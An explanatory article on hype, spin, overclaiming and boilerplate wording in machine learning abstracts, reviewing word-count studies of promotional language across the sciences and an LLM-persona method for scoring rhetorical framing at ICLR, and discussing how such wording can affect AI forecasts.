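# Hype and boilerplate framing in machine learning papers and their effects on forecasts

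## What hype, spin and boilerplate are, and how wording can reach a forecast

Hype in research writing is promotional language that makes a piece of work seem newer, more important or better without adding information about it. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, the first place to look for hype is the abstract, a paper's opening summary. Many people read only the abstract, including some who write news stories, advise governments or make forecasts, which are dated and often numerical predictions of what AI systems will be able to do. If the wording of abstracts sways these readers, it can affect forecasts even when every number in the paper is correct.

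### Definitions

Promotional words are harder to judge in context than to list. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025), a study of funding applications to the US National Institutes of Health, starts with a test in which an adjective is potentially hype if it praises and a reader can delete it without losing meaning. Deleting "innovative" from "We developed innovative technologies" loses no meaning, but deleting "novel" from "This treatment uses a novel approach" leaves "uses an approach", which is almost meaningless. A promotional word can also be true. Batalo and colleagues point out that penicillin was revolutionary, because doctors had no effective treatment for pneumonia before it. Their annotators still labelled all 50 sampled uses of "revolutionary" as hype, although one annotator had looked specifically for justified uses.

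Some writers use "hype" more broadly. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, applies "AI hype" to any performance claim or system description that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. A narrower term for this fault is "overclaim", meaning a claim stronger or broader than the evidence behind it. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which presents a method for detecting overclaims, also allows for partial overstatement, where some parts of a claim are supported and others exceed the evidence. Even a claim worded without adjectives can be an overclaim, as in Thais's example of crediting a model with language understanding on the evidence of a high multiple-choice test score.

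Spin is reporting that leads readers to see results as more favourable than the data support. Research on it comes mostly from medicine. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on the subject. Many of them build on a definition that covers reporting strategies "whatever their motive", so a reader can identify spin by comparing the text with the data, without guessing at intent. Omission is a common form. Among 43 reports of wound-care trials, 32 included at least one statistically non-significant outcome (one that chance could plausibly explain) in the main text, but only 12 included one in the abstract.

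By contrast, an underclaim understates what a system can do or what a result shows. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes one way this happens. In 2017 two researchers showed that small additions to reading-comprehension passages could fool the best programs of the day; the strongest one they studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder of their two test sets. By 2019 a newer program scored 69. The 2017 finding was sound, but later papers misled readers by continuing to cite it as a fact about current systems. Bowman argues that a field that misjudges present abilities in this way will also forecast badly.

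A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty or limits a claim, such as "may" or "on this dataset". Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, contrasts hedges with boosters, words like "clearly" and "prove" that express certainty. Hedges and boosters concern how sure an author is, whereas hype concerns how good the work is. Hedge words are only a rough guide to caution. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the number of hedges in a sentence and its level of certainty. A sentence can express considerable doubt without a hedge word, for example by calling for further research into whether a relationship is causal.

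Qualifications can be as empty as praise. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues asked language models to revise paragraphs from older computer science papers to withstand peer review. In paragraphs that analyse results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra produced 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that had no basis in the text it received, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Two PhD students compared the rewrites with the full papers and judged most of the added qualifications they checked redundant. However, they found that when the model retracted a claim outright, it was mostly correcting a real overstatement.

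Boilerplate framing consists of stock sentences that appear in many papers regardless of their findings, such as an opening remark about rapid progress. A writer at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, said that "every other AI paper I read" seems to start with some version of this remark. The writer thought it was obviously true, since GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not existed a year earlier, but complained that few people state how fast progress has been or whether anyone expected it. Such phrases are becoming more common. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that "recent advancements in" appeared 9.5 times as often in machine learning abstracts once language models were in wide use, while growth in the number of abstracts would explain only a 1.68-fold increase.

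### One result in three abstracts

In an invented example, a team builds a filter that removes near-duplicate examples from a text classifier's training data, and compares it with a baseline (the existing method) on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points on two benchmarks and falls by 2.0 on the third. Training takes 40% longer. Bold below marks the words that give information about the method or its results.

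A hedged abstract might run:

> **We test a filter that removes near-duplicate training examples for text classification. Over five runs, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on two benchmarks and fell by 2.0 on a third. Training took 40% longer. The gains may not extend to other languages, since all three benchmarks are in English.** Other factors may also play a role.

A promotional one:

> Recent years have seen rapid progress in language technology. We introduce a novel and powerful **filter that removes near-duplicate training examples for text classification**. Extensive experiments demonstrate remarkable gains: **over five runs, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on two** highly competitive **benchmarks, with a fall of 2.0 on a third. Training took 40% longer. All three benchmarks are in English.** Our work opens exciting avenues for the field.

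And a spun one:

> **We test a filter that removes near-duplicate training examples for text classification. Over five runs, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on two benchmarks.** Filtering near-duplicates makes text classifiers more accurate.

The promotional abstract is the most irritating of the three, but it contains every measurement in the hedged one. Its plain type is only boilerplate and praise, so a reader can strike that out without losing any measurements. The hedged abstract has some padding too, since its last sentence would fit any paper. The spun abstract is sober in tone and its first two sentences are true, but it never mentions the third benchmark. The mean gain across all three benchmarks is about 0.13 points. The spun abstract's closing sentence also overclaims by turning a mixed result into a general rule, but the abstract would still be spun without it.

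If the baseline had been the best method available, the team might also write "state-of-the-art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers may take this phrase to imply not only the highest average score but also a gain large enough to matter, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the set of tests. The filter wins on two of the three benchmarks, but its mean gain is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the three differences, and Oh treats anything up to a fifth as negligible. Dropping either of the benchmarks it wins would reverse the ranking. "Ranks first on average across three benchmarks" would describe the result exactly and require no extra experiments.

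### How papers appear, and what authors gain

Authors often post a machine learning paper first as a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has checked. They also submit it to a conference, where a few reviewers score it, the authors may reply, and the organisers accept or reject it some months later. Journalists and forecasters can read the preprint before that decision, and may never see a later version.

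Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe how peer review can favour strong framing, though they call their account of the causes speculative. Reviewers prize technical novelty. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague said a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of depth. Conference reviewing also has only one round, so a reviewer who rejects a paper with strong results and inflated claims can't be sure the authors will fix the claims before submitting it elsewhere, and may accept it instead. Overworked reviewers may fall back on a mental checklist, which rewards formulaic papers.

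Money and publicity also encourage hype. Lipton and Steinhardt note that media coverage can attract investors, who have sometimes funded a startup on the strength of one paper. *Hype in Science Communication* (2023), a study of quantum physicists, lists similar motives: the need to catch attention, engage policymakers and secure funding. Thais borrows the term "novelty trap" for a setting in which plentiful money and short deadlines reward researchers for exaggerating the speed and inventiveness of their work and playing down its reliability.

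Competition discourages modest wording. An author who writes "ranks first on average" may look weaker than a rival who claims "state-of-the-art" on the same evidence. Oh finds that the share of abstracts at major AI conferences that mention "state-of-the-art" often exceeds 30%, and doubts that individual authors can change the habit.

Researchers also have reasons not to overclaim. Thelwall notes that overclaiming can lead reviewers to reject an article or readers to question the researcher's skill. AI reviewers may even reward heavy qualification. In tests by Liao and colleagues, they gave higher scores to rewrites full of extra qualifications, and the scores fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. Human readers in a small study found the same rewrites harder to read.

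### Early criticism

Complaints about inflated language in AI predate modern machine learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to researchers giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", because they were assuming what they still had to show. McDermott suggested calling the routine "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone would still believe that it implemented some part of understanding. At the end of the article, McDermott grants that people in other fields would prove to have equally bad faults if examined.

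Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the objection to benchmarks such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs outscored people on tests with names like that, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

Lipton and Steinhardt listed four faults in the papers of their time: speculation presented as explanation, failure to identify which change produced a gain, mathematics that impresses without clarifying, and misuse of language. They illustrated the second with a re-examination of several published improvements in language modelling. The original papers had credited new network designs, but the gains came from better tuning, and a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best when all were tuned equally. They illustrated the fourth with a claim of "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer", which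 hides the difference between sorting test images that resemble the training images and practising medicine under changing conditions. They drew several examples from their own papers. They also took seriously the reply that a fast, noisy literature may advance a field sooner than a careful one. For example, the breakthrough paper on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later proved unnecessary.

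The dispute over names continues in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), which examines terms such as "reasoning" and "hallucination" that have a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. An author can benefit from the everyday sense and fall back on the technical one if challenged. One of its cases is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which popularised having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, that paper leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning. Suspicion of such words can also go too far. Bowman found papers citing a philosophical argument, that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning, as if it were evidence that particular models perform badly.

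### From abstract to forecast

A claim can pass from the author to the abstract, then to a reader, news coverage, policy and finally a forecast, and it can gain or lose strength at each step. The first change may happen inside the paper. Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals asserted their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so someone who read only the abstract would see a stronger version. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. None of the eight journals specialised in machine learning.

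Readers may or may not respond to tone. An expert who looks only at the figure of 1.2 points will treat the hedged and the promotional abstract alike. Readers who retell a claim may shorten it by dropping its qualifications. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) cites earlier work showing that scientists who paraphrase a hedged statement often leave out the hedge, so hedges can be lost before any journalist is involved. There is less evidence about what happens after that. Lipton and Steinhardt point to a European Parliament report that considered rules for robots that "become or are made self-aware". They think it likely that human-like language in research papers was partly to blame, but they do not trace how that language influenced the report.

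Press coverage and science fiction also shape how researchers imagine and describe their own systems, according to Thais, and funding responds to both. Optimistic papers and optimistic forecasts could therefore become more common at the same time without the papers causing the forecasts.

Forecasters can weigh a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that 50% of papers open with a remark on rapid progress when progress is fast, and 45% do when it is slow. The ratio is 0.50/0.45, or about 1.1, so one such opening should raise a forecaster's probability of fast progress from 50% to about 53%. A forecaster who read twenty such openings, treated each as independent evidence and ignored the papers without one would reach 89%. That would be a mistake, because authors copy stock phrases from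 one another and the papers without the phrase are evidence too.

Many forecasters don't use prose at all. In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed, some respondents explained their predictions by extrapolating from earlier benchmark scores or revenue growth. Adjectives have little effect on such forecasts, but omitted results can change them. Someone who took the numbers from the spun abstract would enter a gain of 1.2 points for the filter, while the full results support a gain of 0.13.

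## Counting promotional words across the sciences

Most large studies of hype use a list of promotional words and count how often they appear in a database of abstracts each year. These studies cover millions of abstracts, more than any team of readers could judge. Nearly all the counts show promotional words becoming more common, but they can't show whether the praise was deserved, and the size of the increase depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

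### How a word count works

Researchers who count promotional words must first choose which words to count. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, read random abstracts, searched thesauruses and agreed on 25 positive words, from "amazing" to "unprecedented". Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, instead started from word frequencies. In the abstracts of 901,717 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they found 1,888 adjectives whose frequency in 2020 differed significantly from 1985. Two of the researchers then read sentences from 2020 to decide which of these adjectives were promotional.

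Their test was looser than the deletion test, because a use also counted as promotional if they could replace the adjective with a more neutral one without losing information. An adjective went on the list if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. The two readers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The final list has 139 adjectives, including negative ones such as "dire" and "alarming", which make the problem under study look more urgent.

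Studies commonly count promotional words in two ways. Vinkers and colleagues measured the share of abstracts with at least one listed word. This measure is simple, but it tends to rise as abstracts get longer and can't exceed 100%. Millar and colleagues also counted occurrences per million words, which corrects for length.

Of the invented abstracts about the near-duplicate filter, the promotional one has 68 words, five of which are on the list of 139: "novel", "powerful", "extensive", "remarkable" and "exciting". Its opening remark about rapid progress contains none of the listed words. The spun abstract, which leaves out the bad result, contains none of the 25 positive words and only one of the 139, "accurate", used in its plain sense. Word counts can therefore detect some hype but are close to useless for finding spin.

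Finally, researchers need something to compare the trend with. Vinkers and colleagues tracked 25 neutral words such as "kidney", 100 random words from a list of basic English, and the same positive words in published books. *War in the Abstract* (2026), a study of military language in scientific papers, uses a stricter control, comparing war words with ordinary words of similar frequency. Words such as "battle" and "combat" rose by 32.9%, while their matched words fell by 19.6%, so a general drift in vocabulary can't explain the rise.

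### Positive words in medical abstracts

Vinkers and colleagues searched PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, for 25 positive words in the titles and abstracts of records from 1974 to 2014. The share of records with at least one of these words rose from an average of 2.0% in 1974 to 1980 to 17.5% in 2014. All 25 words became more common, while neutral words did not and random words rose only modestly. In books, use of the positive words rose by 46% between 1975 and 2009. The share of PubMed records with negative words such as "disappointing" rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

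The paper reports "a relative increase of 880%" in positive words. This is almost certainly the ratio of the later share to the earlier one, not the increase. Dividing 17.5 by 2.0 gives 8.75, or 875%, whereas the increase is (17.5 − 2.0)/2.0, or 775%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because an increase of 880% would need a starting share of about 1.8%. In a blog post on their findings, Tijdink, Vinkers and Otte wrote of an increase "to 880%", which fits the ratio. The published 257% for negative words looks like a ratio too, since the rounded shares give an increase of about 146%.

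The slip doesn't change the main finding, but it distorts a comparison. In 20 high-impact journals the share rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, which the paper reports as an increase of 674%. That figure fits a true increase, whereas the overall figure of 880% is a ratio. Comparing the two makes the leading journals look much more restrained than the rest. The increases are roughly 700% and 775% when calculated the same way. The leading journals did end at about half the overall level, perhaps partly because the researchers divided by all publications, and such journals also print many letters and news items without abstracts.

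Vinkers and colleagues did not adjust for the length of abstracts either, but length can't be the main cause of the rise from 2.0% to 17.5%. If positive words occurred at random and at a fixed rate, doubling the length of every abstract would raise the share from 2.0% to only about 4.0%. Abstracts would have to become more than nine times as long for it to reach 17.5%. Missing abstracts could also distort the trend, since PubMed records did not generally include abstracts before 1975, according to the PLOS blog post *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*. But if early records had often lacked abstracts, neutral words should have risen as well.

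### Grant applications and the papers that follow

The share of NIH grant abstracts with at least one of the 139 promotional adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Because that share can't rise much further, the adjectives' rate per million words is more informative. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) put this rate at about 6,000 in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020.

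Millar and colleagues also report a much larger figure, a mean increase of 1,378% among the 130 adjectives that rose. This figure averages the percentage changes of individual words, so words that started out rare dominate it. "Sustainable", for example, occurred once in 1985 and had risen by 25,157% by 2020. Adjectives as a whole made up about 10% of the text in both years, so applicants were choosing more promotional adjectives rather than using more adjectives overall.

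*Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) covers 2,394,480 abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research, in which 133 of the same 139 adjectives had become more common since 1985. "Novel" had the largest absolute rise in both grants and papers. For 128 of the adjectives, the trend in papers correlated with the trend in grants, and the researchers suggest that scientists partly reuse the wording of their applications when they write up results. This is plausible, since an application takes weeks to draft, but any two series that rise for 35 years will correlate, whatever the cause. The researchers also compared grants and papers only within the same year, so the correlations can't show which changed first.

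### Seventeen million abstracts in 23 fields

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, extended the count beyond medicine. Of nearly 30 million journal articles published from 2000 to 2024, they kept the about 17 million that had a usable abstract and a reference list. They then measured how often the 139 adjectives appeared per word of abstract. The rate rose in all 23 fields. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science has overtaken it. Mathematicians use these words less, though their rate also grew markedly in the last few years.

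The ranking of computer science calls for some caution because the 139 adjectives came from medical grants, and several of them, including "efficient", "robust" and "scalable", name technical properties that computer scientists measure. Comparing a field with its own past is safer than comparing it with another field. Another limitation is that the sample consists of journal articles, while machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. At NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, promotional words per 100 words of abstract rose by about half between 2015 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

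The rise in promotional words sped up from 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. To see whether AI writing was linked to the rise, Cunningham and colleagues took the 300 words most over-represented in AI-written abstracts, such as "delve" and "underscores". In computer science and engineering, these words were more than three times as common in 2024 as in 2020. Among recent abstracts in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter with the most AI-associated words had about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the fewest.

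The method itself produces some of that 30%, because "groundbreaking" is both one of the top ten AI-associated words and one of the 139 promotional adjectives. An abstract that contains it scores higher on both measures. A florid writer who used no AI would also land in the top group. The timing of the acceleration is better evidence that AI tools contributed, although it can't show how much.

Cunningham and colleagues examined only abstracts, which authors may polish more than the rest of a paper. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares abstracts with body text for 20 words that AI tools favour. Between 2015 and 2025, these words rose from 0.240% to 0.548% of the text in preprint abstracts, and from 0.110% to 0.254% in the body. At least for these words, abstracts overstate the frequency in the full paper, with about twice the share found in the body, but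 they show nearly the same growth (128%, compared with 131% in the body).

### What word lists get wrong

Many of the listed words also have non-promotional uses. "Significant" usually means "important" in a grant application, but in a journal abstract it mostly refers to statistical significance. Millar and colleagues count it as a promotional adjective, but Vinkers and colleagues count it as neutral. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, had to account for "stellar", which in astronomy often refers to stars. The PLOS blogger gives "supportive care" as another example, and doubts that "systematic" or "reproducible" should count as hype.

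"Novel" is the most important case because it grew the most. Batalo and colleagues read 50 uses of it in recent NIH abstracts and judged only 36% of the uses they could classify to be hype. Their guidelines are stricter than the earlier test, which let a reader replace "novel" with "new". In grants, "novel" rose by 1,054 occurrences per million words. If 36% of its uses were hype throughout the period, hype accounts for only about 380 of those additional occurrences.

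Judging individual uses of a word is also harder than judging the word itself. Batalo and colleagues' three annotators initially disagreed on 119 of 550 sentences. They settled 106 through discussion and discarded the other 13. They had the most trouble with "emerging" and "latest", because authors often use both words to describe the background to a study rather than the study itself.

A more serious problem is that people draw up these lists with recent writing in mind. Peter Sheridan Dodds, a computer scientist quoted in Nature News' *‘Novel, amazing, innovative’* (2015), pointed out that equally positive words may once have been common and then fallen out of favour. The list of 139 adjectives is open to this objection because its compilers judged each one by its use in 2020. They would have found few examples of an adjective that applicants used for praise in 1985 and later abandoned.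 Results from a field that was not used to make the list suggest that the bias is real but limited. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* reports that only 87 of the 139 adjectives became more common in that field, yet the average number per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6.

Words can also lose force when writers often use them to exaggerate, a process linguists call semantic bleaching. By 2020, "novel" appeared in 36% of NIH grant abstracts and "critical" in 25%. If readers now take these words to mean little more than "new" and "important", a rising count overstates the rise in hype.

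A list of adjectives can also undercount promotion, because it misses praise that authors express in verbs, in whole phrases or by leaving out caveats. Millar and colleagues cite related work that found words such as "perhaps" declining in NIH applications while verbs such as "demonstrate" became more common. One alternative is to work without a list. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024) borrows a method from research on excess deaths in the Covid pandemic. It searches more than 14 million biomedical abstracts for words that became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT than earlier years would predict. This can reveal words that nobody thought to list, but someone still has to decide which of them are promotional.

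Despite these faults, the upward trend is well established, although its size is not. The trend doesn't depend on one list of words. Only 10 of Vinkers and colleagues' 25 words are among the 139 adjectives, and when Cunningham and colleagues repeated their analysis with those 25 words and 55 from another study, they got very similar results.

### Why promotional words became more common

Competition for grants and journal space is the usual explanation. Vinkers and colleagues favour it but did not test it.

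Funders may have directly encouraged applicants to use promotional language. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, searched 16,495 NIH funding announcements for 139 promotional adjectives and found all but one. The adjectives' combined rate rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. One announcement from 2020 asked applicants how they would keep up "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". The NIH also tells applicants that reviewers will score "innovation", so an applicant who calls a project innovative is partly responding to that criterion. However, the trends in announcements and applications correlated for only 55 of the adjectives, and the researchers did not match individual applications to the announcements they answered.

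Some of the change reflects fashion in wording. In NIH grants, "major" and "important" together fell by about 400 occurrences per million words, while "critical" and "key" rose by about 1,000. Some applicants may have swapped one word for another, but that would explain less than half of the increase, and in journal abstracts "important" became more common too. The change may also be part of a broader shift in style. *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing*, by Bas, describes an analysis of nearly 21 million abstracts that links this shift to efforts to write more clearly and hold readers' interest. Norms also differ between disciplines. *The Use of Positive Words in Political Science Language*, by Weidmann, Otto and Kawerau, found a marked increase in political science, but a much smaller one than in the natural sciences.

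Writers working in a second language probably explain little of the increase in promotional words. Vinkers and colleagues found more positive words among authors outside Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US, but the gap was only about 31 points, apparently on the same scale as the overall figure of 880. The comparison also relies on authors' addresses, which are a poor guide to language. It places researchers in Canada and Ireland in the non-English group and a Chinese researcher in Boston in the English one.

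If the fields that grew were always more promotional, their growth could raise the average even if no author changed style. This can't be the main cause either, because Cunningham and colleagues found increases within all 23 fields. Changes of topic within a field are harder to exclude. For example, a psychologist who writes about happiness will use positive words without promoting anything. *Has Psychology Become More Positive?* examines whether positive words spread in psychology abstracts because of positive psychology, the study of subjects such as happiness and good character.

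Some of the praise may also be accurate. Vinkers and colleagues could not rule out that research had improved. Peng and colleagues measured the innovativeness of 11,550 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, by how unusual their combinations of references were. An extra percentage point of promotional words, or about twice the usual amount, went with a score 1.4 points higher. Since the typical score was about 6 points from the median, promotional words are only a weak sign of originality.

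## Measuring framing in machine learning papers separately from results

Authors with strong results have good reason to use strong words, so a rising count of promotional words could mean that authors exaggerate more or that they have more to report. Word counts from machine learning conferences can't distinguish between these explanations. In 2025, a team at the University of Michigan and MIT instead compared each abstract with alternative abstracts written from the same methods and results.

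### Promotional words at NeurIPS

In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan count promotional words in 24,772 NeurIPS papers as part of an argument for writing standards at the conference. Their word categories come from Millar and colleagues' study of grant abstracts. The rate rose from 1.10 promotional words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, an increase of 54%. In the *SciZoom* collection, abstracts of NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025 average 181 words. If abstracts were the same length in 2015, the rise is from about 2.0 promotional words per abstract to 3.1.

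About a fifth of NeurIPS abstracts since 1987 appear to contain none of the listed words. This estimate comes from the percentile that Rangarajan and Krishnan report for their own abstract, which also contains none.

They ran the same count on arXiv preprints. The rate rose in machine learning and, more slowly, in arXiv's other fields, and the gap widened faster after 2022. By 2024, machine learning preprints used words about novelty at about 2.2 times the 2015 rate, and words about scale at about 3.0 times. Some of the increase in words about scale may reflect real growth, since models and datasets became much larger over the same years.

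Counting praise also doesn't show whether it is earned. "Remarkable gains" is hype for the hypothetical near-duplicate filter, whose results were mixed, but the phrase would be fair if the filter had raised scores by 20 points on all three benchmarks.

### How the rhetorical score works

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, ask how else an author could have described the same work. They sampled up to 1,000 submissions a year from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, for a total of 8,485 papers from 2017 to 2025. They call framing strong if it widens a paper's implications, for instance by claiming general use or stressing novelty, and weak if it narrows them, such as by stating prerequisites and limitations.

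OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini first extracted each paper's methods, experiments and results, leaving out the surrounding narrative. A language model then wrote 30 new abstracts from each extract, each in a different persona. Some personas are types, such as a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" or an "Overly Cautious Statistician", and others imitate well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Every prompt specified an academic style that was "not too promotional", and each new abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length.

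The researchers also tried three of the personas on their own paper. As a mid-career academic with a history of harsh reviews, the model wrote that the links between style and citations "should be interpreted cautiously", but as an assistant professor at a top university, it wrote that style "exerts measurable influence on research visibility".

Next, GPT-4o compared abstracts of the same paper two at a time and picked the one with the stronger, more sensational claims. To set up the scale, the researchers had it compare every pair of personas on 20 papers, which took 8,700 comparisons. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. The model gives each persona a strength, and the probability that persona A beats persona B is

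P = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. The rhetorical score is the natural logarithm of the strength, and the 30 personas average 0 on this scale. The industry researcher persona, for example, scores 1.53, which means a strength of 4.62. The cautious statistician scores −1.84, a strength of 0.16. The industry researcher's abstract should therefore win 4.62/(4.62 + 0.16), or 97%, of the comparisons between them. If two abstracts are only one point apart, the stronger one should win about 73% of the time.

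Finally, GPT-4o compared each real abstract with its 30 persona versions, and the researchers chose the score that best fit the abstract's wins and losses. Suppose a real abstract beats the cautious statistician's version and loses to the industry researcher's. Based on those two results alone, the best estimate is halfway between the two personas' scores, at about −0.15, where each result has a probability of 84% under the model. The other 28 comparisons make the estimate more precise. An abstract that won all 30 would otherwise get an infinite score, so the researchers added a mild assumption that extreme scores are rare.

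The score measures framing rather than overclaiming, because GPT-4o is asked which abstract is "more overclaiming" but is given only the two abstracts, without the results. The score could still reflect some spin. If most of the persona versions mention that the near-duplicate filter did worse on the third benchmark, a real abstract that leaves this out will probably look bolder beside them. But the method relies on the reported results without checking them, so it would treat a gain over a badly tuned baseline as a real gain.

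Qiu and colleagues tested whether people agree with GPT-4o by recruiting 42 people with computer science degrees, who made 420 judgements on 69 pairs of abstracts. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 61 of the 69 pairs (88.4%). Only 24 of the pairs included a real abstract. The other 45 compared two personas, which may be easier to tell apart because the researchers designed them to differ.

The scores depend little on which personas are used. When the researchers repeatedly split the 30 personas at random into two halves and scored every paper with each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.89.

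Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They gave a model each paper's abstract, methods and results and asked it to rate overclaiming from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 2 or 3, which is too coarse to rank papers. The ratings also failed to predict media attention, and papers with higher ratings tended to have fewer citations. The researchers count this against direct rating, but a good measure of overclaiming need not predict attention. If readers cite overclaiming papers less, accurate ratings would correlate negatively with citations.

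### Trends, reviewers and attention

Average rhetorical scores fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and then rose sharply after 2023. Qiu and colleagues' group averages imply a mean of about −0.97 for 2017 to 2023 and −0.56 for 2024 and 2025. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a typical recent abstract would beat a typical earlier one about 60% of the time if both described the same work. The change is modest compared with the spread among individual papers, whose scores range from −4.74 to 4.53.

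Framing is strongest in applied areas such as computer vision, language processing and computational biology, and more conservative in theoretical areas such as kernel methods. Papers on fairness, privacy and interpretability fall in between. These differences make the trend harder to interpret, since the average could rise simply because more authors submit applied work.

The rhetorical score has almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (−0.015). Qiu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since reviewers read the whole paper and ICLR's criteria don't include style. But framing could still influence reviewers. If researchers use bolder framing to compensate for weaker work, the framing could raise ratings by about as much as the weakness lowers them.

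Evidence from a journal is more mixed. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, analysed 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. Like Peng and colleagues, they measured originality by unusual combinations of references. A more promotional introduction went with more favourable comments on novelty among highly original papers, and with more disagreement between reviewers among moderately original ones. However, all of these papers had passed review, and the study used the published introductions, which authors may have revised to satisfy the reviewers. Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with their earlier preprints and found the novelty-related content largely unchanged in more than 80%.

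Outside peer review, strongly framed papers get more attention. After adjusting for review scores, subfield and year, Qiu and colleagues found that each extra point of rhetorical score was associated with about 24.5 more citations (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 37). An extra point in the average review score was associated with about 89 more. The number of promotional words was also positively associated with citations, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

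An extra point of rhetorical score was also associated with about 3.2 more "posts" and 2.5 more tweets. The paper defines posts as mentions in news outlets and blogs, but its separate figure for blog mentions is only 0.03. "Posts" may therefore be a total that includes tweets, in which case most of the extra media attention came from Twitter users rather than journalists.

These are correlations, and review scores are only a rough guide to quality. The analysis doesn't adjust for how well known the authors are or how hard they promote their papers, and a famous laboratory may both write boldly and have a large following. Experiments that change only the wording are a better test of whether framing itself sways readers.

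### Whether AI writing tools explain the rise

Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract that the recent rise is "largely driven by the adoption of LLM-based writing assistance" (LLM stands for large language model). Their evidence supports the weaker claim they make later in the paper, that the rise is "more consistent with" the spread of AI tools than with an independent change in authors' behaviour.

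They sorted submissions into ten groups by rhetorical score and estimated AI use in each group with an existing method. The method infers the proportion of AI-written text in a large set of documents from patterns in their language. It can't determine whether any single abstract is AI-written.

| | 2017–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rhetorical score, lowest tenth | −3.73 | −3.53 |
| Mean rhetorical score, highest tenth | 2.16 | 3.14 |
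| Estimated AI use, lowest tenth | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Estimated AI use, highest tenth | 0.5% | 20.9% |

Across the ten groups from 2024 and 2025, average rhetorical score and estimated AI use correlate at 0.904. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual papers, so the correlation for single papers is probably much weaker. The researchers call the increase monotonic, but estimated AI use falls from 11.1% in the second-lowest group to 10.0% in the third.

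Qiu and colleagues have two good arguments that this result isn't caused by the method mistaking bold human writing for AI writing. In the papers from 2017 to 2023, nearly all of which predate common use of AI tools, estimated AI use stays below 1% even in the most rhetorical group. And among the persona abstracts, which are all AI-written, bolder personas don't get higher estimates (the correlation is 0.04). *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that removing 139 promotional words from grant abstracts barely changes estimates of AI use. The estimates before and after removal have correlations of 0.95 to 0.97.

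The checks don't show that AI tools caused the bold framing. Authors who use the tools may differ from those who don't, for example by working in applied areas or writing under more time pressure. Qiu and colleagues note that two-thirds of their personas wrote more boldly than the original authors, and take this as a sign that language models tend towards strong rhetoric. But the researchers chose the personas and told several to be enthusiastic, visionary or ambitious.

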